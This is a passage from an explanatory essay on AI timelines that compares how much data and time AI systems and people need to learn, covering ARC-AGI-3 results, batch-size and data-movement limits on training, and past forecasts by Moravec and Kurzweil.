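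The brain might have a better learning rule than backpropagation, which neural networks use to work out how much each parameter contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have proposed many alternatives since 1949, and according to Gwern, all of them perform about as well as backpropagation or worse. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, as suggesting that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The failure of the known alternatives is only weak evidence against a better rule in the brain, since the brain's rule may not be among them. Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor depends on that possibility.

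Hinton has also long offered an explanation that doesn't depend on the brain having a better learning rule. A brain has about 1e14 synapses but lives for only about 1e9 seconds, so it has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Language models have far fewer parameters relative to their training data. GPT-3 had only about 0.6 parameters for each token of its training text, while a person who has heard 1e8 words has about a million synapses for each word. The brain might therefore be built to learn a lot from each experience by using far more connections than the resulting knowledge would seem to require.

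Gwern proposes that very large networks, trained in very large steps on a small but varied dataset, might skip past solutions that memorise the data and settle on ones that generalise. He rates his proposal as unlikely and suggests testing it by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

*Baby Scale* incidentally includes a small test of Hinton's idea. When trained on the 2.8 million tokens from all 20 families, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters scored 67% on grammar, and one with 39 million scored 63%. The larger model had 44 parameters per token, already far more than GPT-3, and the extra parameters seem to have helped. But the two sizes scored about the same when trained on a single family's data, and a person has over 20,000 times as many connections per word as the larger model. According to the Chinchilla fit, extra connections alone can't close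 the data gap, so Hinton's explanation requires a training method that makes better use of them.

None of these explanations has strong enough evidence to account for the whole gap. The best supported is that earlier learning makes later learning faster. Frank's data show a very large acceleration, and trained models also learn new things from far fewer examples than their first training takes.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

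Developers have usually chosen training methods that save computation, because text was plentiful. Now that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, some researchers are asking how well a model can learn from a fixed amount of data with nearly unlimited computation. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that BabyLM can test this, because it limits the number of words and the number of passes over them but not the FLOP.

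In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens, about as many as a teenager might have heard. With ordinary training, adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made the results worse, because the models began to memorise the text. The researchers prevented this by raising the setting that keeps parameter values small to 30 times its usual strength. Results then kept improving as the models grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved them further. The researchers estimated that, with unlimited computation, the combined method would need about a fifth as much data as their starting method to reach the same loss. Feng and Frank similarly found that stronger settings against memorising and longer training usually worked better for small training sets.

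A factor of five is useful, but it closes less than one of the gap's four to six orders of magnitude. It shows that part of the gap comes from developers' choices. They had little reason to make models learn more from each word when computing was expensive and text was free.

### Learning something new after training

All the figures so far are for networks that start from random parameters. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Gwern argues that networks, when compared like for like with people in this way, are roughly as good at learning from little data.

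One of his examples is a test of learning a language from a book. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. These models translated worse than a person who had studied the same material. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model did about as well as that person. Both the model and the person already knew English and a good deal about how languages work, so neither was learning the way a baby does.

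ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability, because it comes with no book. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of original video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight. Most games take a person a few minutes.

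The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives this formula for a completed level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took, and $h$ is the number taken by a slightly better than average person among those who completed the level. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and an AI that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so in a five-level game, an AI that fails only the last level can score at most 67%. The final result is the average over all the games.

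When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved two very different results on the same private set of games, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports:

| Software connecting the model to the game | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $19,000 |

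With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

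Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes two tests. Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models with one another, but 99.9% is arguably better for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

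With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, once a model has worked out the rules, it tends to play about as efficiently as a person.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems always need far more experience than people to learn something new, but it covers only a narrow kind of learning. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and a person can finish one in minutes. A new employee spends months learning a job with vague rules, where mistakes may be discovered only much later. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

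Preparation for this kind of test could also have helped. The foundation believes that leading models had absorbed a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numerical code for the colours although the prompt never mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI trained Astra on.

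### Keeping the two amounts of data apart

A forecast needs one figure for the data in a system's first training and another for what the trained system needs to learn each new task. If the first training takes $D_0$ words and each of $n$ later tasks takes $d$, the total is

$$D_0 + n d$$

A current model's initial training data, $D_0$, may be 1e13 words, while the data it needs to learn something new, $d$, can be as little as a book or a few hundred moves in a game. The initial training happens only once, so if the model is copied a million times, $D_0$ comes to 10 million words per copy, about as many as a young child hears.

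These two figures are easy to confuse. The 10,000 lifetimes that AlphaStar spent learning StarCraft, which Cotra cites in support of her penalty, are an example of $D_0$ and would be a poor estimate of the experience a trained general model needs to learn its next game. Some people who doubt AI in the workplace make this mistake when they assume that a system must learn every new job from scratch.

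Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that machines now learn as efficiently as children. Astra needed few moves per game, but it had already been trained on an amount of data that OpenAI hasn't disclosed and that was almost certainly far larger than any child's experience. If developers wanted human-level ability in a field with little existing text, and what a model had learned elsewhere didn't carry over, they would again face something like $D_0$.

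People have a $D_0$ too. The adults who tried the ARC-AGI-3 games had decades of experience with objects, goals and probably other games, so comparing them with Astra is a fair test of learning a new task. But an untrained network still needs 10,000 to a million times as many words as a baby does.

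## Estimating how long learning would take on the clock

A machine can need more data than a child without needing more time. A modern training run processes 10 trillion words in a couple of months because thousands of chips work on different parts of the text at once. The disagreement is over how long a machine would take to learn skills that can't be learned from stored text, because each attempt depends on the result of the last.

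### The case for a thirty-year wait

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a child strapped to a chair from infancy who can only take in films, sounds and tastes. They doubt that anyone could find a mixture of these that would let the child stand up as an adult, speak, write and go to college. People learn nearly everything important by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, and they build each skill on earlier ones. Learning a complicated job this way takes 20 to 30 years.

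A faster computer might learn more from each result, but it can't make the next result arrive sooner. In their example, an AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, refining its technique after each, needs as long as a human chef would. They also doubt that a machine could manage with much less practice. Evolution has put people under heavy pressure to grow up faster, yet we still take many times longer than almost any other animal.

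They expect the hardware for human-scale models to arrive only shortly before 2043. If the algorithms were also ready by then, developers would have a machine that could learn to be a chemist or a lawyer, but it wouldn't finish learning until 2073.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider three ways round this:

- Developers could build realistic simulations of each job and let the AI practise there, but there are a great many jobs and most are hard to simulate.
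- They could record people at work, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train on the recordings. The hope is that the result would pick up new jobs quickly, as a graduate does. It isn't clear that this would work or that people would agree to it.
- They could have many machines practise in the real world at once and update one shared model. This wastes some effort, since a hundred kitchens might all bake from the same bad recipe before anyone corrects it.

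They also wonder whether developers would try any of this when ordinary teaching would work within a generation. They give a 40% chance that someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people in time for 2043, and say even this may be too high.

The figure of 20 to 30 years includes a lot of time that a machine wouldn't need. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 117,000 to 175,000 waking hours in that period, and a machine that never slept would get through them in 13 to 20 years. Baking a hundred soufflés one after another, at 45 minutes each, would take only about three days. For the total to reach decades, there would have to be thousands of exercises as long as that one, all dependent on one another. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe many skills as trees of smaller skills, whose branches a machine could explore at the same time. The learning time would then depend on the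 longest branch, whose length they don't estimate.

The comparison with other animals is also weak evidence. Evolution could shorten childhood only by methods available to animals, and animals can't copy a trained brain or combine what two brains have learned.

### Three limits on training time

The wall-clock time $T$ can't be shorter than any of three quantities:

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{C}{R},\ N t,\ W\right)$$

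As before, $C/R$ is the time the computation takes and $N t$ is the time for $N$ successive steps. $W$ is the longest wait for an event that no one can speed up. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether patients survive five years after a treatment has to wait five years, no matter how many patients there are.

The table gives $C/R$ for 100,000 chips. One column assumes 4e14 useful FLOP/s per chip, about what an H100 achieves on 16-bit numbers. The other assumes 7e15, the rate for a Rubin on 8-bit numbers.

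| Training compute | At 4e14 FLOP/s per chip | At 7e15 FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor | 7 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1e27 FLOP, with Cotra's penalty | 290 days | 17 days |
| 1e29 FLOP, a lifetime at 1e20 FLOP/s | 80 years | 4.5 years |
| 1e30 FLOP, a lifetime at 1e21 FLOP/s | 800 years | 45 years |

Developers would not start an 80-year run, because a run started later on a faster machine would finish first. In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI analyzed this trade-off between starting now and waiting, and concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months are unlikely to make sense. Faced with the times in the bottom rows, developers would therefore wait for better chips or buy more of them.

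In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes estimates 140 days for the top row of the table. He starts from AlphaStar, which by his figures used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, and multiplies by ten. The learner would experience about 80 subjective seconds for every second on the clock. His estimate is about 480 times the table's seven hours only because AlphaStar's hardware was that much slower than 100,000 H100s.

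A single brain-like learner that had to live through its 30 years in order couldn't finish in seven hours, though, because it would have to run 40,000 times faster than a brain. If its chips must exchange messages after every simulated millisecond, and each exchange takes at least a microsecond, it can't run more than 1,000 times faster than a brain, so 30 years take at least 11 days. Memory may slow it further. The 347 Rubins that could hold a brain-sized network can read each stored byte 67 times a second, and the average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 impulse a second. If the program wastes no reads, the learner can run at about 67 to 670 times the brain's speed and complete the 30 years in 16 to 160 days.

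Byrnes makes a rougher argument for similar speeds. He estimates that silicon is about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, the simulation would run at 100 times real time. Thirty simulated years would then take about 110 days. None of these estimates comes close to decades unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith estimates or the learner has to wait for the outside world.

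### How many steps must follow one another

Neural networks learn in steps. In each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the previous one finishes. But the examples within a batch don't depend on one another, so different chips can process them at the same time.

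Larger batches reduce the number of steps, up to a point. With a small batch, chance differences between examples largely determine the adjustment, so averaging over more examples makes each step more useful. With a very large batch, the average is already accurate and further examples add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for reaching a fixed level of performance:

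$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Training takes $S$ steps and $E$ examples. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps needed with unlimited examples, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples needed with unlimited steps. At the critical batch size, $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, training takes $2S_{\min}$ steps and $2E_{\min}$ examples.

Suppose the chef needs at least 100 soufflés, and at least 10 rounds of baking however many ovens are available. The critical batch size is then 100 / 10 = 10 soufflés per round.

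| Ovens | Rounds | Soufflés baked | Time at 45 minutes a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 83 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 15 hours |
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 | 8 hours |

With ten ovens, the chef is more than five times faster and uses less than twice as many ingredients. Going from ten to a hundred cuts the time by less than half and uses over five times as many ingredients. So the hundred kitchens in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's example would be wasteful, but a smaller number would save most of the chef's time.

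Whether parallel practice helps much therefore depends on the critical batch size, which varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found values from about 20 examples, for a simple network that copies pictures of digits, to over 10 million, for teams of five playing Dota. The value was lower for a simplified version of Dota with one player on each side. They expect larger values for harder tasks and for tasks in which rewards are rare or come late, because each example then gives a noisier indication of what to change. Practicing with many copies should therefore help most when training AI on complicated jobs.

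In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the model's size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) similarly finds that the number of steps needed at each batch size hardly changes as models get larger, but does change with the amount of data. The minimum number of steps therefore also grows only as the square root of the data, so a learner that needs 100 times as much text needs only about ten times as many successive steps.

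Bergsma and colleagues also quote an earlier fit for a small model, which gives the batch size at which training takes 20% more data than the minimum. Extrapolated to 1e13 tokens, the fit gives a batch size of about 30 million tokens. Training would then take about 400,000 steps, or 47 days at 10 seconds a step. At the critical batch size, which is five times larger, training would take 16 days and use 67% more data than at the smaller batch size. No batch size could bring the time below about 8 days. These figures extrapolate far beyond a small experiment, so they are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

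The formula doesn't always hold. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested it under a training schedule that many developers now use, in which the size of the adjustments stays constant for most of the run. Early on, smaller batches needed less data, as the formula predicts, but later, larger batches needed less. Small enough batches never reached the target. Their replacement formula still has a minimum number of steps, so some learning must still happen in sequence, but it suggests that parallel training can need less data than the older work implied.

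Developers can also change the batch size during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and then enlarged them. Their billion-parameter model ended up slightly better than the one from the original training run, with 43% fewer steps.

All these experiments used examples that were available on demand. They show how large $N$ is, but $t$ could still be long if each step had to wait for something to happen in the world.

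### Whether copies can pool what they learn

Suppose ten copies of a partly trained machine each spend an hour on a different subject. One reads about trucks, one watches a baking programme and one builds a virtual sandcastle. Can someone then combine them into one machine that has learned all ten subjects?

Copies of today's neural networks can largely pool what they learn, and developers already train them this way. Identical copies of a model work on different examples, then average their proposed adjustments and apply the result to every copy. They don't have to merge at every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight copies train separately for hundreds of steps between merges. The combined model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication.

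A brain-like algorithm might not let copies learn separately and then combine what they learned by averaging their connections. Each brain wires itself differently as it learns, and if two machines stored the same word in different connections, averaging those connections could erase the word from both. Some subjects also have to be learned in order. A student who hasn't learned multiplication gets little from a lesson on exponents, so ten copies can't learn ten successive chapters of a textbook in the time it takes to learn one.

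Byrnes takes the pessimistic view as his working assumption, so his estimate of 140 days allows for no merging. If merging works even partly, the time should be shorter. Brains don't merge, but this is little evidence that their algorithm forbids it, because no animal has ever had a way to try. Neural networks are one powerful kind of learner that can pool experience on a huge scale. The need to learn things in order is harder to avoid, but it limits the depth of a curriculum rather than its breadth, and much of the difference between a graduate and a school-leaver is breadth.

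### Moving data between chips

Adding chips also helps less and less because they have to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a training run could get within three months, using H100s and the methods of the time:

| Training compute in three months | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1e28 FLOP | Chips stay busy |
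| Above 1e28 FLOP | Chips increasingly wait for data |
| About 1e30 FLOP | Even with special high-speed links, delays start to leave chips idle |
| Above 1e31 FLOP | The run is impossible |

The final limit is latency, the time even the shortest message takes to arrive. A network processes each batch one layer at a time because each layer needs the previous one's output, and the next batch must wait for the whole sequence to finish. Adding chips speeds up each layer's arithmetic but doesn't shorten these delays, and eventually they take up the whole three months.

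Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections might allow runs up to 100 times larger. Beyond that, developers would need much larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, and both may be hard to achieve. Bergsma and colleagues measured square-root growth in critical batch size, which gives some reason to hope that larger batches will work.

Even the lowest of these limits is 10,000 times the lifetime anchor, so data movement wouldn't delay a machine that needed only 1e24 FLOP. It would matter a lot on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain, which puts a lifetime of computation at 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, in the range where chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Finishing that much computation in three months would take 1.8 million to 18 million Rubins, even if they kept up their usual speed. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 4.5 to 45 gigawatts.

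### How long real training runs take

Leading companies rarely say how long their training runs last, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published detailed figures for one. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3's main training took less than two months on 2,048 chips and covered 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to about 63 million tokens. That is roughly 235,000 steps of 20 seconds each.

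We can estimate Grok 4's training time from its compute. xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Memphis site in 2025. At 4e14 useful FLOP/s each, they would perform the required 5e26 FLOP in 72 days. So the run probably took months rather than years, although it used over a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3's. Developers have increased training compute mostly by adding and improving chips, and have lengthened runs only slightly.

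These times cover a single run. They leave out the months of small experiments before it and the testing after it, which can easily take longer than the run.

### Games, robots and cars

Learning by trial and error can be much faster in a simulated world than in the real one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing nonstop, at an hour a game, would need about 5,000 years. AlphaZero played many games at once, but it still had to make about 700,000 updates one after another, each taking less than a twentieth of a second. If each update had to wait for an hour of play in the real world, the training would take 80 years.

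AlphaZero is therefore evidence for both sides. Learning can take hundreds of thousands of successive steps and still finish soon if each step is quick, but it would take decades if each step took an hour. AlphaStar's 14 days of training support the same conclusion for StarCraft, a game with hidden information that requires much longer plans.

Robots come closer to the soufflé problem, because a real leg can't swing a thousand times faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one GPU. The controller learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and it then worked on a real robot. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reported similar training times for two-legged robots. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and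 Sanders cited walking as a task that AI still did badly, and noted that DeepMind's best recent attempt relied on simulation. Simulation has since worked well for walking. Cooking and tidying are much harder, because dough, cloth and the insides of cupboards are harder to simulate than a floor.

Driving is their main example of slow learning. They listed 31 forecasts, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive, most of which had already failed. By their count, the industry had spent about $100 billion, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had worked on the problem for 14 years without matching human drivers. They blamed slow and expensive feedback. A chess program can determine the winner immediately, while a car company has to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. Simulators help, but they are limited by how accurately they model the behavior of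 real drivers and pedestrians, which is much of what the car has to learn.

Some of that pessimism was justified. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, one of Waymo's main rivals, in December 2024. But Waymo reported in February 2026 that it was giving over 400,000 driverless rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By its own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo still operates only in areas it has prepared for, and its safety figures come from those areas.

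Self-driving cars took about 15 years to go from a serious project to a large service. Most of that time went on inventing better methods, collecting examples of rare situations, and convincing regulators and passengers that the cars were safe. This history is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to invent a good learner and make it reliable than of how long a good learner has to practise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders need to know the practice time, because their argument assumes a machine that already learns as well as a person. A teenager with a general understanding of the world learns to drive in some tens of hours, and a machine that learned equally well would need no longer.

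### Learning while at work

Most AI models can learn from their prompts, but their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Developers have made some progress towards machines that learn on the job, which would be more like human apprentices.

The clearest commercial example is a version of the third workaround, described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Cursor, which sells a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. The company releases a version of the model, collects these reactions, trains on them and repeats the process. The service handles over 400 million requests a day. Each round took one and a half to two hours, which allows 360 to 480 successive rounds a month. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Here $t$ is a couple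 of hours, but each round draws on the experience of many thousands of people.

This works because accepted edits provide immediate and plentiful feedback. Adding new knowledge to a single model is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Afterwards it answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones. A person who starts a new job doesn't usually forget the last one nearly as much. Until someone solves this, models will learn most lasting skills in large training runs that mix old and new material.

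### Where feedback is slow

$N t$ matters much more for some kinds of work than for others. For illustration only, the table assumes that each skill takes 1,000 successive rounds of feedback.

| Task | Time until the result | 1,000 rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Write code and run its tests | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Bake a soufflé | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| Run a restaurant for an evening | 1 day | 2.7 years |
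| Set a company's quarterly plan | 3 months | 250 years |
| Plant and harvest a crop | 1 year | 1,000 years |

Simulation can further shorten the times in the upper rows. Running many restaurants at once would make each day's lessons more reliable, but a day would still take 24 hours.

The jobs in the bottom rows are less hopeless for machines than they look, because people don't learn them through 1,000 rounds either. A farmer who works for 40 years sees 40 harvests. Farmers and executives learn mostly from teachers, books and colleagues, and from small signs during the year that things are going well or badly. A machine can read faster than they can, and thousands of machines on different farms could share results after each harvest. So machines can speed up most of the learning that people do in the jobs with the slowest feedback.

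The hardest skills for a machine to learn are probably those that people learn through thousands of attempts and that no simulator reproduces well enough. Nursing, plumbing and looking after small children may be like that. If such a skill took 10,000 consecutive rounds of an hour each, learning it would take about 14 months without a break, however many machines took part. That delay would matter to a company, though it is much shorter than a childhood.

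Byrnes considers a stronger version of this problem, in which a machine would need tens of thousands of consecutive hours of handling objects and talking to people to reach human level. Even on an infinitely fast computer, 20,000 hours would take over two years and 80,000 would take nine. He thinks this is very unlikely, because he expects developers to train the machine mostly on videos, books and virtual worlds, which they can speed up, and to add a little real experience at the end. People make the reverse switch easily, since someone who has lived only in the real world quickly learns to move around in virtual reality.

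### Skipping the wait by copying

Only the first machine has to go through any of this, because its owner can then copy it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also suggest saving the machine at useful stages. A company could keep a copy with the equivalent of a chemistry degree and train further copies in every branch of chemistry at the same time. The total wait is then one general education plus the longest specialist course.

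Copying also helps developers build later models. They can continue training an old model, or use it to generate examples and grade answers for a new one. This works best when the old and new models are similar. A brain-like machine with a completely different design couldn't use a language model's parameters, but it could still learn from the model's examples and grading.

In principle, someone could also skip the education by copying an adult human brain. This would require a map of the brain's wiring, the strength of its connections and good models of its cells. Work on the worm *C. elegans* shows that the wiring map isn't enough by itself. Researchers have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons for decades. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the leaders of the OpenWorm project hoped to simulate the worm successfully by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but in 2023 the project still couldn't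 make a simulated worm crawl or eat. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated a worm that zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. But they had to adjust the strengths of the connections until the model behaved correctly, because the wiring map doesn't include them.

Work on larger brains has sped up. In 2024 scientists published the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it that year to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about 500 million synapses. A human brain has 200,000 to 2 million times as many, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse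 brain in this way. A person's memories and skills also depend on the strengths of those synapses, which researchers can only partly infer from images. Emulation would remove the wait for learning, but it looks further off than a system that learns from scratch.

### Repeated runs and the move to industry

A first attempt may fail, but Byrnes thinks that one or two full-length runs might be enough after many smaller experiments. As far as he knows, OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, with settings it had worked out on smaller models. Developers may also be able to repair a disappointing model instead of starting again. Two runs of 140 days would take about nine months. Elsewhere, Byrnes guesses that replacing what evolution contributed would take 10 to 100 runs. Those would take 4 to 38 years one after another, but developers could do many of them in parallel.

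Byrnes expects a longer delay before the full-length runs start. A new brain-like algorithm would probably begin as slow, awkward research code, and engineers would have to rewrite it, spread it over many chips and perhaps design new ones. He compares this with deep learning, which took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that made it famous in 2012, to the billion-parameter GPT-2 in 2019. He expects a new algorithm to need only three to six years, because the data centres, trained engineers and willing investors already exist. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, fits the low end of that range, since Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and OpenAI released GPT-3 three years later. But the transformer was a new kind of neural network that ran well on existing chips, so a more radical change could take longer.

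On Byrnes's assumptions, training adds less than five years, and going from understanding the algorithm to having a finished system could take less than ten. He claims only that this is plausible, meaning it has a probability above about 25%. Most of those years would be spent on engineering, which more chips or faster learning would shorten only a little.

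## Turning the estimates into a date and checking them against the record

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster compares it with the compute developers already have and the rate at which that compute grows. Suppose the largest training runs today use $C_0$ FLOP, human-level AI needs $C$, and the compute available grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The wait in years is then

$$T = \frac{\log(C/C_0)}{\log g} + L + E$$

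where $L$ is the time the machine spends learning and $E$ is the time engineers need to build it. The growth factor usually refers to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

If the gap is a thousandfold and compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the first term is about 5.4 years. If compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it is about 2.9 years. The blogger Scott Alexander gives both rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected the slower rate, while Epoch AI's data show the faster one. The table also includes a rate of 2.5, which Cotra's inputs imply for the years after 2025.

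| Gap to close | Years at 2.5 times a year | Years at 3.6 | Years at 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 million times | 15 | 11 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion times | 23 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 1e17 times, from a human lifetime to all of evolution | 43 | 31 | 17 |

Replacing Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 1e20 makes a lifetime's computation 100,000 times larger. That delays the date by about 13 years at the slowest rate but only five at the fastest.

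Each year a machine spends learning delays the date by a year, so Byrnes's 140 days hardly matter. At the fastest growth rate, the computing requirement would have to be 31 orders of magnitude higher to cause as much delay as a 30-year education. For someone who thinks learning could take decades, its length therefore affects the date more than any other input. If learning takes months, the computing requirement and the growth rate matter most, though the three to six years that Byrnes allows for engineering can matter as much as either.

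The formula overstates the wait if engineers can work while compute is still growing, and understates it if growth slows, which it eventually must. Closing a millionfold gap in 5.8 years would take about 1,750 times as much physical compute, with better algorithms supplying the rest. If chips became 40% more cost-effective each year and training runs took no longer, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $250 billion over that period.

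### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain rose over time. He first counted switching operations in the brain and got about 1e12 operations a second. By 1974, he recalls, he had worked out that transistors were becoming a hundred times cheaper every decade, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might connect enough single-chip computers to reach that speed. He raised his estimate to 1e13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and to 1e14 by 1998.

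Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec's 1988 forecast had supercomputers reaching 1e13 operations a second by about 2010 and strong AI arriving at around the same time. The hardware existed by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator was running at over 3e13 FLOP/s, rather than arriving in 2008 as Yudkowsky writes, and strong AI didn't arrive in either year.

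The 1998 forecast has done better. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 1e14 operations a second before 2030. He was interested in machines costing about $1,000, because a humanlike machine makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC of January 2023 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. The card alone cost more than $1,000, but 2030 is still a few years away.

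Moravec allowed much longer for human-level ability. He pictured human skills as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improve, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he similarly wrote that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. These forecasts put human-level machines 20 years or more after cheap hardware, whereas his 1988 forecast had left no gap between them.

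Moravec also noticed that AI researchers don't necessarily get more computing power when its price falls. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running on machines that performed about a million instructions a second. Funding fell and more research groups had to share it, so they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the dating formula, $g$ therefore has to include spending as well as prices.

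Kurzweil was too optimistic about how soon cheap hardware would match the brain. In 2001, according to Yudkowsky, he put the brain at 2e16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The card in Byrnes's PC was about 240 times slower than that. Low-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 1e16 and expected personal computers to reach that speed by about 2020, but they didn't.

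His date for human-level AI, 2029, hasn't passed yet. He proposed the Turing test as the measure, and machines have already passed short versions of it, though a short chat is a weak test of human-level ability. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

Yudkowsky raised a different problem with Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain in 2023 and then to keep improving at the usual pace for decades. If machines could do research as well as people, and much faster, they would speed up the development of new chips, so assuming a constant growth rate would no longer make sense at about the time computers matched the brain.

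### Why Cotra's date was too late

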